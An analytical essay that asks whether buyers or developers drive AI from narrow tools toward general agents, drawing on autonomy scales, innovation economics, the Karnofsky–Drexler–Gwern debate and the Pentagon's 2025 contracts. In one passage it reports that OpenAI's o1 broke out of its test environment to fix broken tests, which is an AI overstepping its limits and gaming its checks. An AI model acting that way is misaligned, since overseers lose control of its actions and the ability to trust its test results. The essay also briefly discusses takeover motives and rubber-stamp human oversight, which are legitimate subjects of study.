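# Whether customer demand pulls AI toward narrow tools or general agents

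## Breadth, autonomy and how to tell demand from supply

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) products that range from narrow tools to general agents. A narrow tool does one task or a small set of tasks, such as translating text or flagging suspicious card payments. A general agent accepts many kinds of goals and takes its own actions to reach them, such as searching the web, running code or sending email. Since about 2023, the large AI developers have put a growing share of their effort into agents. This may be because customers want general agents, or because general agents suit the companies that build them and customers buy what is on offer.

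Whether buyers or developers are pushing AI toward general agents matters for forecasts and regulation. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that general ability could come from many task-focused services, with agents as one optional product among them, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. That outcome is more likely if buyers prefer bounded products. A rule that restrains buyers will do little if the pressure comes from developers.

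*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The definition from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. A refund bot that follows a fixed script meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. In a study that Lassiter and Bent cite, some people hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go. So when a company says it has bought "agents", that conveys little unless one also knows how many kinds of work the system does and how much of that work it does alone.

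### Two scales

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do. Autonomy is how far it carries a task without a person directing or approving its steps. A system can easily have a lot of one and little of the other, but people tend to confuse them because the products that get the most attention have a lot of both.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy and generality on separate six-point scales. Autonomy runs from A.0, a system that can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, a system that does everything without oversight. Generality runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets A.3 and G.1. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, gets A.2 and G.3, since it can translate, advise and write code but waits for a person to start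 each exchange and check the result. A Waymo self-driving car is the most autonomous of the three at A.4, since it drives without human control in most circumstances, but it gets only G.2 because it does nothing except drive.

Crossing the scales gives a grid with four corners, and real products fill all of them.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Google Translate, which translates the text a person supplies and stops | Waymo's self-driving car |
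| General | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude Code, with its requests for permission switched off |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, belongs in the general row because a system that can write and run code can do many other kinds of computer work. Its column depends on how the user configures it. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that the voice assistants Alexa and Siri need a person's input for most steps, whereas Claude Code can complete many steps from a single prompt if the user sets it up that way. Stein's general point is that configuration determines an agent's autonomy, whatever tools the agent has.

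Buyers also want generality and autonomy for different reasons, so evidence of demand for one is not evidence of demand for the other. A buyer who is tired of managing thirty software contracts wants generality. If the aim is to spend fewer staff hours on invoices, the buyer wants autonomy and may be happy with a system that does only invoices.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most convenient scale for autonomy, with five levels defined by the role that remains for the user. At every level, the agent has the same model and tools and gets the same request, which is to help the user work out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

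At level 1 the user is an operator. The user decides to look for reports first and data later, and does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis, and can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

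At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, request changes or pause the work, but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without seeking comments and stops only when it needs the user, for example at a login screen or a step that requires a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the original request into a finished report with code and charts, and the user has an activity log and an emergency off switch.

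Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A strong agent that must consult its user before each action ranks low on their five-level scale, while a weak one can run unattended if the task is simple enough. One of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which works through high volumes of sums in the background. This seems right, but capability still limits autonomy, because a developer cannot make an unreliable model useful at level 5. The test that Feng and colleagues propose measures this limit. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement, adds involvement a level at a time, and records the least involvement the agent needs to pass a chosen success rate. People may actually run the agent with less autonomy than the test shows is possible, and that difference reflects the buyer's preferences.

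Scales of this sort are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and compares them with the car industry's levels of automated driving. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply the five levels to thirty products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

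*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) offers companies one rival scale, based on who carries out the action and how much harm it could do: the agent observes (L0), drafts (L1), prepares an action for a person to approve (L2), executes low-risk or reversible actions within set limits (L3), or executes high-impact work under continuous monitoring (L4). The same number can mean different things on the two scales, since an L3 agent in this scheme acts without asking, while a level 3 agent in the other keeps consulting its user.

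### The model and the product

The AI product that a customer sees is a model with several layers built on top of it. The model is the trained network that produces text or decisions, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The layers are instructions, permissions, an interface, and "tools" in the engineer's sense of functions that the model can call.

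A narrow tool can therefore be built on a general model. A bank can take a frontier model, connect it to one database, instruct it to answer only questions about mortgages, and put it on its website. The model could also write a sonnet or debug a program, but customers can use it only for mortgage questions. If the bank also lets the assistant act, for instance by booking an appointment or requesting a missing document, it has built a bounded agent, meaning an agent that runs on a general model with a set task and fixed permissions or steps. deVadoss argues that agents in companies must be bounded in this way, choosing among actions only within explicit limits of authority and policy.

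The upper layers can greatly change a product's character. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools. In Stein's catalogue of 177,436 agent tools, one tool lets an agent send cryptocurrency through a single exchange, while another lets it move the mouse and click on anything on the screen, which gives it access to most of what a person can do at a computer.

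Whether sales suggest demand for general or narrow AI depends on which layer is counted. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty agents they studied run on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the market looks general at the model layer. At the product layer, the same spending may be going to narrow tools such as mortgage assistants. A developer can report booming demand for its general model while every customer uses that model to build something narrow. Supplier push at the model layer can therefore coexist with customer pull at the product layer.

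### Demand pull and supply push

Economists of innovation have argued since the 1960s about what gives a technology its direction. A technology may take a certain form because buyers want that form (demand pull) or because of its makers' costs, aims or strategy (supply push). Much of the literature uses the somewhat narrower idea of "technology push". In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2021) describes push as a breakthrough making new products possible, and pull as inventors steering their research toward a market they expect to find. Push and pull reinforce each other, since research follows markets and people discover needs after they see an invention.

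Most early studies favored demand pull as the explanation for innovation. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviewed eight studies from both sides of the debate. In one of the best known, Myers and Marquis (1969) found that the primary factor was the market in 45% of successful innovations, manufacturing needs in 30% and a technical opportunity in 21%. They added the first two figures and attributed three-quarters of innovations to demand.

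The weak point is that the sample includes only successful products. A product that sold well must have had buyers, so such a sample will always make demand look important. Another study, Project SAPPHO, included failures but paired each with a success aimed at the same market, so it may have screened out inventions that had no market yet. High-fructose corn syrup, a great commercial success, is the sort of case this design can miss. A history that Chidamber and Kon summarise traces it to medical research on cell metabolism.

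Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) raised a deeper objection in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. As Chidamber and Kon report it, the objection was that the pull studies had confused human wants, which have no limit, with market demand. Evidence of demand pull has to show that the demand curve shifted, meaning that buyers will take more at the same price than before. The same objection applies to AI agents. Nearly everyone would like an assistant that does all of their work without mistakes, but people wanted that in 1995 too, so the want cannot explain why agents arrived in the 2020s.

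Sales figures alone cannot show whether customer demand is pulling AI toward narrow tools or general agents. In a classic example of the problem, the economist Henry Moore published what Moore called a new type of demand curve in 1914, on which the price of pig iron rose as output rose. Philip Wright, reviewing the book a year later, explained that it could be a supply curve. Wright joked that ironmakers who trusted the curve would quadruple their output and wait for prices to go up, in a passage reprinted in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025).

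*Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) explains that each observed pair of price and quantity is a point where supply and demand cross. If only demand shifts, the points trace the supply curve, and if only supply shifts, they trace the demand curve. If both shift, the points trace neither. *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927) argues that a line fitted to the points will resemble whichever curve shifted less.

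The same mistake is possible with AI. Stein found that "action" tools, which let an agent change something rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, as measured by downloads. This rise does not by itself show a growing appetite for agents that act, because models also improved over those months, and buyers whose tastes had not changed would have used more of a better product.

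Wright's remedy, in a 1928 appendix, was to find an outside factor that shifts only supply or only demand. If O is the percentage deviation of output from its average, P is the same for price, b is the elasticity of supply (how strongly output responds to price) and S is any shift in supply conditions, then O = bP + S. The factor A, such as the price of a substitute, affects demand but not supply conditions. Multiplying the equation by A and summing over all observations gives ΣAO = bΣAP + ΣAS. Because A is unrelated to S, ΣAS is zero, so b = ΣAO / ΣAP. Wright applied the method to butter and flaxseed.

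A law that made companies liable for every unsupervised AI decision would reduce what buyers will pay for autonomous agents without changing the cost of building them. Events that shift only one side of the market like this are rare. AI products also differ from one another far more than batches of pig iron do. Even for a single uniform good, separating demand from supply is still a research problem when markets differ in ways nobody can observe (Gaarder, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, *Supply and Demand with Market Heterogeneity*, 2026).

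Hötte's own study covers 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, using patents to measure innovation and flows of goods to represent the market. The results support push, but not pull, as a driver of growth and innovation. For AI, this is only a weak reason not to assume that customers determine what gets built, because patents are a poor guide to how people use a technology and the data contain no software companies.

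### Four tests

In place of a clean statistical estimate, there are four questions that one can put to each case.

1. Did buyers ask for this form before vendors offered it?
2. Which form do buyers choose when both are available at similar cost?
3. Does use last once mandates, discounts and trials end?
4. Do buyers lift their limits on a system when its reliability improves?

A customer request that predates the product is about the best evidence of demand pull. The absence of such requests is only weak evidence against it, because few people ask for something they have never seen. The origin of an innovation is also hard to identify. Chidamber and Kon quote a British team, Langrish and colleagues, whose members shared the same facts about an innovation and still disagreed about where it had started.

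Who inside the organisation asked for the AI also helps distinguish demand from supply. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) describes the adoption of AI in knowledge work as often driven by workers, because a general-purpose chatbot takes mainly time and attention to use, so its use can spread without any decision by the firm. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of practitioners, lists encouragement from senior leadership, automation gains and cheaper models among the reasons for restructuring products around agents. Workers who bring in a chatbot unprompted are showing demand, at least for breadth. An executive who tells every team to find a use for agents might be responding to a vendor's sales pitch rather than a real business need.

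Choices between available products are a form of revealed preference, which is what buyers want as shown by what they choose, pay for and keep using rather than by what they say. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, offers similar evidence, although it relies on self-reports. Chatbots had partly replaced writing assistants for 24% of users and completely replaced them for 20%. For web search, the figures were 34% and 5%. Many people therefore moved at least partly from a narrow product to a broad one when both were available. They were choosing breadth rather than autonomy, since a chatbot responds only when prompted. Narrow tools also remained in wide use, with 94% of respondents using machine translation and 80% using chatbots.

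The condition "at similar cost" matters a great deal, because vendors set the prices. In an invented example, a company can buy separate narrow tools at $40,000 each, or a general platform for $200,000 plus $10,000 to adapt it to each task. The platform is cheaper only if the company has at least seven tasks. Six tasks cost $260,000 on the platform and $240,000 with separate tools, while seven cost $270,000 and $280,000.

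A company with ten tasks to automate will buy the platform even if it has no preference for generality. If the vendor cuts the fixed price to $100,000, the platform is cheaper from the fourth task on, and sales of general systems rise even though buyers want the same things as before. An observer with only the sales figures would probably attribute the increase to demand.

Mandates and giveaways also distort the evidence of demand. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) studied wind power, where government policy created a market worth billions of dollars. Filings of highly cited patents fell steeply just as that market appeared. Part of Nemet's explanation is that inventors were unsure the policies would last long enough to repay them. With AI, management orders to use an assistant, free licences and pilot budgets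 may not last either. Use that continues after they end is much better evidence of demand than use while they run. It still isn't proof, since a company that has retrained its staff and moved its data onto a platform may stay because leaving is expensive.

The question about limits concerns only autonomy, and simple arithmetic shows why reliability matters to it. Suppose a person checks each task an agent completes, at a cost of h per task, and catches a share k of the errors. Errors occur at rate e, and each uncaught error costs L. The expected cost per task is h + e(1 − k)L with the check and eL without it, so dropping the check saves money when the error rate is below h / (k × L).

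In another invented example, a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $500. Checking is then worthwhile if the error rate is above 1.25%. If an uncaught error costs only $50, the threshold rises to 12.5%. The same buyer, with the same attitude to AI, would therefore supervise an agent that gets 5% of tasks wrong in the first job and let it run unchecked in the second. Heavy supervision does not necessarily mean that a buyer dislikes autonomy.

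Suppose the error rate in the $500 job then falls from 2% to 1%. A buyer who cares only about cost will drop the check. The better model serves as Wright's outside factor because it changed what was on offer without changing the buyer's tastes, so the buyer's response reveals demand for autonomy that unreliability had held back. If the buyer keeps the check at 1%, it is for a reason the formula leaves out. The law may require a signature, the average loss of $500 may include a small chance of a ruinous one, or the buyer may want to stay in charge.

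Feng and colleagues worry that reviewers will stop paying attention and approve everything. If inattention cuts the share of errors caught from 80% to 20%, the threshold in the $500 job rises from 1.25% to 5%, and a buyer may drop the check because it is no longer worth its cost, even though the agent has not improved. If software instead cuts the cost of a check from $5 to $1 and reviewers still catch 80% of errors, the threshold falls to 0.25%. Cheaper checks give buyers a reason to keep supervising agents they would otherwise have let work alone.

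## The dispute over whether tools become agents

People argued about whether users would keep AI systems under supervision long before any company sold general agents. An early and influential case for "tool AI" is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The institute expected such a machine to pursue a goal of its own and wanted to make sure that goal was safe. Karnofsky replied that a very intelligent machine did not have to pursue a goal at all.

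Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but does not drive the car. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then shows the user A, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries A out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, and so leave the acting to the user.

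Karnofsky expected three objections: that an AI able to rewrite its own code would turn into an agent, that a tool would have to act in order to collect data, and that people would build agents in a race for power. On data collection, he suggested that a tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. This already allows a tool's autonomy to grow with its reliability. On the race for power, he proposed security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents. None of the three objections concerns ordinary customers who like a tool's advice but would rather not carry it out themselves.

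A system administrator described that customer in the comments under Karnofsky's post. Once one of the administrator's programs answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible, often as a background process, and considers "Question-answerer->tool->agent" a natural progression. This is real demand for autonomy. But each program automates one process that the administrator already understands, so the progression leads from a narrow tool to a narrow agent. The administrator also could not see anyone in the job wanting a program that improved itself.

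### Drexler's model

Karnofsky had described a single program that gives advice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described how an industry of task-focused AI systems could become as capable as an AGI.

AI systems are products of research and development. Developers define a task, train a system to do it, test it, release it and later replace it with a better version. The released system can be fixed software that learns nothing new while it runs. Self-driving cars, for example, can send their driving data to a central development process, which then produces an upgrade for every car. People learn and perform with the same brain, and Drexler thinks this has misled writers into expecting an advanced AI to keep changing itself as it works.

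These products provide services, meaning they do tasks for clients. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's favorite example is translation. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task still ends once it has translated the text. A system can therefore have broad knowledge of the world without having open-ended goals.

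Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. The generality comes from the collection of services. Developing a new service is itself a task, so a collection that includes service development can expand to cover whatever clients ask for.

If progress in AI makes it possible to automate every kind of human task, it also makes it possible to automate AI research. In 2017, researchers were already using automated searches to find better network designs and training algorithms. Automated research can speed itself up, because it produces better components that make further research faster. This loop runs through many separate systems with different jobs, so it does not require a single machine that rewrites itself.

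In this world, agents are one kind of product among many. Drexler expects services to include stable agents with set tasks, and he counts driving a car as a service. The report's heading "AGI agents offer no compelling value" refers to something much stronger, a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. A company that buys a refund agent, or gives a coding agent one job at a time, is buying a service in Drexler's sense, even if nobody supervises the work. Strong sales of such agents would therefore not refute the model.

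### Which of Drexler's claims depend on customers

Much of the report is about engineering, and would be true or false whatever customers wanted.

| Claim | Does it depend on what customers want? |
| --- | --- |
| A system can have broad knowledge and still do one bounded task | No |
| Separate services can automate AI research without a self-modifying agent | No |
| A collection of services can do anything that one general agent could do | No |
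| AGI agents offer no compelling value | Yes. Buyers must care about getting tasks done, and must not pay much extra for one system that does everything by itself |
| Asking people for advice will often be economical and effective | Partly. It depends on what people's time costs and on how much clients want to be asked |
| Senior decision makers will keep strategic decisions for themselves | Yes. They must prefer to keep their authority when an AI could decide as well |

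Drexler's defense of the claim about compelling value depends on customer demand. He argues that military and economic competition reward concrete services, and that what matters about a service is its scope, quality, reliability and the time, money and effort needed to get it. Effort is the weak point, because a buyer who has to find, connect and manage forty services may well pay more for one agent that takes care of everything. Drexler answers that coordination is also a service, so the client could deal with one seamless interface that passes work on to the other services.

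This is a fair answer, but it makes Drexler's model harder to test. A customer who wants a single assistant to talk to could be satisfied by one general agent or by a hundred narrow services behind one screen, and may never know which they are using. Demand for a system that accepts open-ended goals and decides for itself how to pursue them would be evidence against the model, but demand for a single point of contact is not.

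Drexler accepts that competition will give AI direct control where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. For slower strategic decisions with higher stakes, he argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader who keeps the final choice loses very little. Handing over that choice as well would add more and more risk for less and less benefit. This argument is persuasive for national strategy or a merger. But most purchases of AI are for work like handling invoices and customer complaints, where there is plenty of time for a person to check the output, but checking may cost more than it saves.

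Drexler also concedes that people "will want AI systems that plan and act in the world," and he expects somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. That motive would come from researchers rather than customers. According to *Delegated agents in practice*, *Reframing Superintelligence* leaves out another possible route to agents, which is the incentive software companies have to personalise their services. Unlike translation, a service built around one person has no natural boundary. A user who likes how it handles the calendar may soon want it to answer email and book flights as well, and it could become a general agent without anyone having asked for one.

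### Gwern's economic argument

The best-known case against tool AI is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern. It argues against Karnofsky and predates Drexler's report, but defenders of general agents have since used it against both. It makes two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument begins with the delay people cause. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the step that does not get faster limits the gain from speeding up everything else. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and a better AI does the remaining work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s). However large s gets, this factor stays below 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. No improvement to the algorithm can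 make the firm's decisions more than twice as fast, and its competitors measure their advantage in fractions of a second.

The problem is hard to see with Google Maps, because it gives one answer and the user acts on it once. Many jobs involve a long series of actions, each depending on the result of the last. In a hypothetical example, an AI system takes 100 actions at two seconds each, and a person spends 30 seconds approving every one. The job takes 3,200 seconds, 94% of which is spent on approvals. A model ten times as fast reduces the total only to 3,020 seconds. If the person approves just the plan and the final result, the job takes 260 seconds with the old model and 80 with the new one.

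So Gwern is right that step-by-step approval looks worse as models get faster. But the example shows that a buyer can recover nearly all of the lost time while still approving the plan and the result. The pressure to drop supervision is therefore strongest where supervision is most intrusive, and quite weak where it is lightest. Amdahl's law is also about delay, which matters far more to a trading firm than to an insurer that has promised an answer within a week. The insurer can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, and has to decide whether they are worth their wages.

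People can also make the results worse, which is a stronger objection to keeping them involved. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which teams of humans and programs compete. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to the program and picking from its suggestions. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. Human players now mostly prepare openings.

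Chess has an unusually clear goal, and once the program finds better moves, the person has nothing to add. But someone who commissions a building or a drug trial may not know exactly what they want until they see the options. Drexler makes this point about engineering design, where finding out what people want is part of the job. The chess example is therefore a good guide to tasks with a fixed measure of success, but not to those judged by what the client wants.

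Gwern concludes that autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want". On this view, people would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions. That is true, but Mowery and Rosenberg's objection to the early studies of innovation, that they confused wants with demand, applies here too. A commuter who would love to be in a driverless car may still use the map because the car costs too much or they don't trust it enough.

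Gwern admits that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always exist. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because adoption would count as evidence of the pressure, while a lack of adoption could be blamed on some obstacle. Testing it requires finding cases where the obstacle has gone and seeing whether buyers then adopt agents.

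The examples also support a weaker claim than the conclusion. Trading algorithms, chess programs, autopilots, military drones and self-driving cars are all narrow systems with a lot of autonomy. They are evidence that buyers will remove people from a task when they benefit from it, but almost no evidence about whether buyers want one system that does many tasks. In another example, YouTube switched from predicting the next video to a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The company running the system chose the more agent-like version, and viewers did not have to ask for it.

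### Gwern's argument about intelligence

Gwern gives more weight to the second argument, that an AI that can choose its own actions will learn and reason better than one that cannot. On this argument, the best agents will outperform the best tools even at giving answers, which is what the tools are designed to do.

"Action" has a broad meaning here. Within a single computation, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep working. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from and how large each adjustment should be, and it can request new data where it is most uncertain. Another algorithm can choose the network's design. A system can also experiment on the outside world. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, and became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never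 appeared in human games.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees at which a part fails. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. If the engineer instead uses each result to choose the next temperature, each test can halve the remaining range, and ten are enough. In general, reaching an error of size ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) examples instead of 1/ε. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and real problems usually give smaller gains.

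The essay also gives what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so become a tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof compares only performance, but buyers also pay for the extra training and for the damage when an agent acts wrongly.

If Gwern is right, agency spreads because it is a good way to make capable models, so the push comes from supply rather than customer demand. A developer whose customers wanted only a chatbot would have the same reasons to let its training process pick examples and run experiments.

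An agentic development process also doesn't have to produce an agent for the customer. A training algorithm that picks its own examples can produce a system that only translates. Drexler separates development from the finished product, so nearly everything on Gwern's list fits inside the services model as research automation. Whether AI companies automate that research with narrow services or with general coding agents is a separate question.

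The real conflict between the two is over actions a system takes while in use. If a system that can search the web, run code and order laboratory tests gives much better answers than one that cannot, then a buyer who wants a tool only for good answers would end up with an agent. How often this happens depends on how much a system has to act to give a good answer. Translating a contract must require far less action than finding out why a factory keeps stopping.

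*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, the AI is itself one of those resources and may be the most effective one. The best plan may therefore put the AI in charge, regardless of what the person wanted when asking, though the person still has to accept the plan.

### The debate after Drexler's report

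Early readers took the services model seriously, but most did not accept all of it. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought the ideas were important but was skeptical of many of the conclusions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote a widely read summary with objections, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Shah agreed that services would arrive first, since systems assembled from parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But Shah expected a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build one. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems that engineers had built from separate components.

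In a comment on the summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why nobody would combine services into an AGI agent as soon as it was possible, and suggested that many people would do so for the chance to take over the world before others had prepared their defenses. This motive is again the race for power, which does not involve ordinary customers. Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that services could already do whatever the agent could, so building one quickly would not let anyone take over the world, but added that unified agents seemed to work better. Dai doubted that this was Drexler's position, since the report discusses at length how to defend the world against AGI agents.

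The blogger Scott Alexander raised three doubts in *Book Review* (2019). Tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, may need general intelligence. Agents may be easier to train than services. And it may be impossible to separate thinking well from choosing what to look at and whom to ask. Alexander also reasoned that if services are less effective than agents, there will eventually be pressure to build agents, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

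All three doubts are about what is technically possible. Their only link to customer demand is the assumption that customers will buy whatever is most effective. That is sometimes true, but many buyers accept a weaker product that is cheaper or easier to control, so the assumption needs its own evidence.

Large language models settled part of the argument. In 2019 Alexander, explaining Drexler's view, wrote that Google Translate and AlphaGo were different AIs and that there was no reason to build one that did both jobs. A few years later, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he accepted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. His argument that one general agent would be harder to build than a set of services had become much weaker, and he now thought somebody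 would probably build general agents.

Drexler kept his conclusion about value. A general model is easy to adapt to a particular job through instructions and further training, which makes specialised products cheaper. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were worth more than teams of task-focused ones. He attributed the continuing interest in unitary agents to inertia, a habit of picturing AI as a person, and bragging rights. If he is right, the push toward general agents comes almost entirely from the people who build them.

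Shah's prediction has held up better for models, and it fits the finding by Staufer and colleagues that nearly all of thirty agents run on three model families. But customers use products, and it is still unclear whether they will confine a general model to set tasks or let it act freely. A buyer who wants to tell a machine to make money and does not care how, for example, would have an obvious use for an agent with no set task. Cheap services would help with each part of a business, but this buyer would still have to choose the business and run it.

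Another position is that people will build useful agents, but large models trained to predict fixed data will do most of the intellectual work. An agent would then be a fairly thin layer on top of a model that does not act. The same model could be sold as a tool or as an agent, and product designers and their customers would largely decide how autonomous to make it. Turning a tool into an agent would also take little effort. Within a few weeks of OpenAI making GPT-3 available to outside developers in mid-2020, someone had reportedly connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. This user wanted autonomy before any vendor sold it, although one experimenter doesn't show that there was a market for it.

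*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes that developers have this much choice. It argues that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developer wants an agent. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is common, customers who ask for a tool will get one with some initiative. Training a model to solve hard problems would also weaken the claim that the intelligent part of the system merely predicts.

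The same page also gives a much simpler reason for the move toward agents, that AI companies are building them on purpose because their users want them. *AGI isn't just a technology* likewise describes agents as desirable because they can actually do things, and endorses Gwern's essay. These are claims about demand, but they could mean that users want a broad assistant, an unsupervised one, or both.

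The companies' behavior cannot settle the dispute. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes OpenAI and its competitors as in a "fierce race to win market share", with Anthropic releasing in late 2024 an agent that operates a computer and Google building a prototype of a universal assistant. A company might join such a race because its customers keep asking for agents, because it expects them to ask later, or because it fears that a rival will turn out to be right. Only the first reason is direct evidence of what customers already want.

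### What evidence about buyers would count

Drexler and Gwern both expect AI to take over fast tactical decisions, so autonomous trading or missile defense doesn't favor either view. Nor does some demand for agents, which both also expect. Their predictions differ in the cases below. The row on choosing between products tests Shah's objection more than Gwern's, because Gwern's economic argument is about autonomy.

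| What to observe | Evidence for Drexler's view | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of slow, high-stakes decisions, after the AI has become as reliable as the people checking it | Buyers keep the final choice | Buyers hand over the final choice |
| Limits on a general agent as it improves | Buyers still give it set tasks and fixed permissions | Buyers keep widening its tasks and permissions |
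| Choice between one general agent and several bounded ones at similar cost and quality | Buyers choose the bounded ones | Buyers choose the general one |
| Competition between firms | Firms that keep people in charge of important decisions hold on to their customers | Firms that remove people win customers through speed, price or quality |
| Who moves first | Vendors offer open-ended agents, and customers use them for bounded tasks | Customers ask for open-ended agents, or build their own, before vendors sell them |

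The market could favor generality without autonomy, or the reverse. A market full of unsupervised single-purpose agents would support Gwern on autonomy and Drexler on task-focused services. If buyers instead preferred one broad assistant and approved all its important actions, that would count against both Gwern's economic argument and the prediction that buyers choose bounded products.

Both sides expect companies to restrict agents that still make too many mistakes. The informative cases are therefore those where mistakes have already become rare, as in the fourth test.

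A formal approval step can also remain in place after people have stopped exercising real control. Gwern suspected that pressure of work was turning the people who oversee US military drones into rubber stamps. Such an organisation would still appear in a survey as keeping a human in charge. More useful measures are how often reviewers reject or change the AI's proposals, how long they spend on each case, and whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

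## What the Pentagon asked frontier AI developers to build

Outsiders rarely see what large customers ask AI companies to build, because both sides keep their contracts private. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is a partial exception. One lawsuit forced it to release contract papers, and another put its negotiations with a supplier on the public record.

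### The 2025 contracts

On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would help it "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", from combat to office administration. An agentic workflow is a series of steps in which an AI agent does some of the work. The phrase could cover an agent that only files travel claims or one that drafts a war plan, so it shows an interest in autonomy but doesn't specify how much autonomy.

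The $200 million figures do not measure demand either. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the department would pay only for the work it ordered, and an official declined to say whether it had ordered any.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives more detail, drawing on more than 400 pages that the news site obtained in 2026 through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts also called for repeatedly refining the models for problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

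These purposes are broad. The Intercept mentions no requirement about how many tasks one system must do or which steps a person must approve. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. As far as the public text shows, the department bought access to general models, and to the engineers who make them, before it had decided which products to build. This is demand for general models, but the products built on them could still be narrow or general.

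### Suppliers that advise their customer

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The department can give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI, and the companies give feedback on those plans. Google's agreement, for example, has the company "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI". The companies also agreed to brief officials on likely future uses of frontier models, run simulated scenarios with them, and forecast the risks of their own products.

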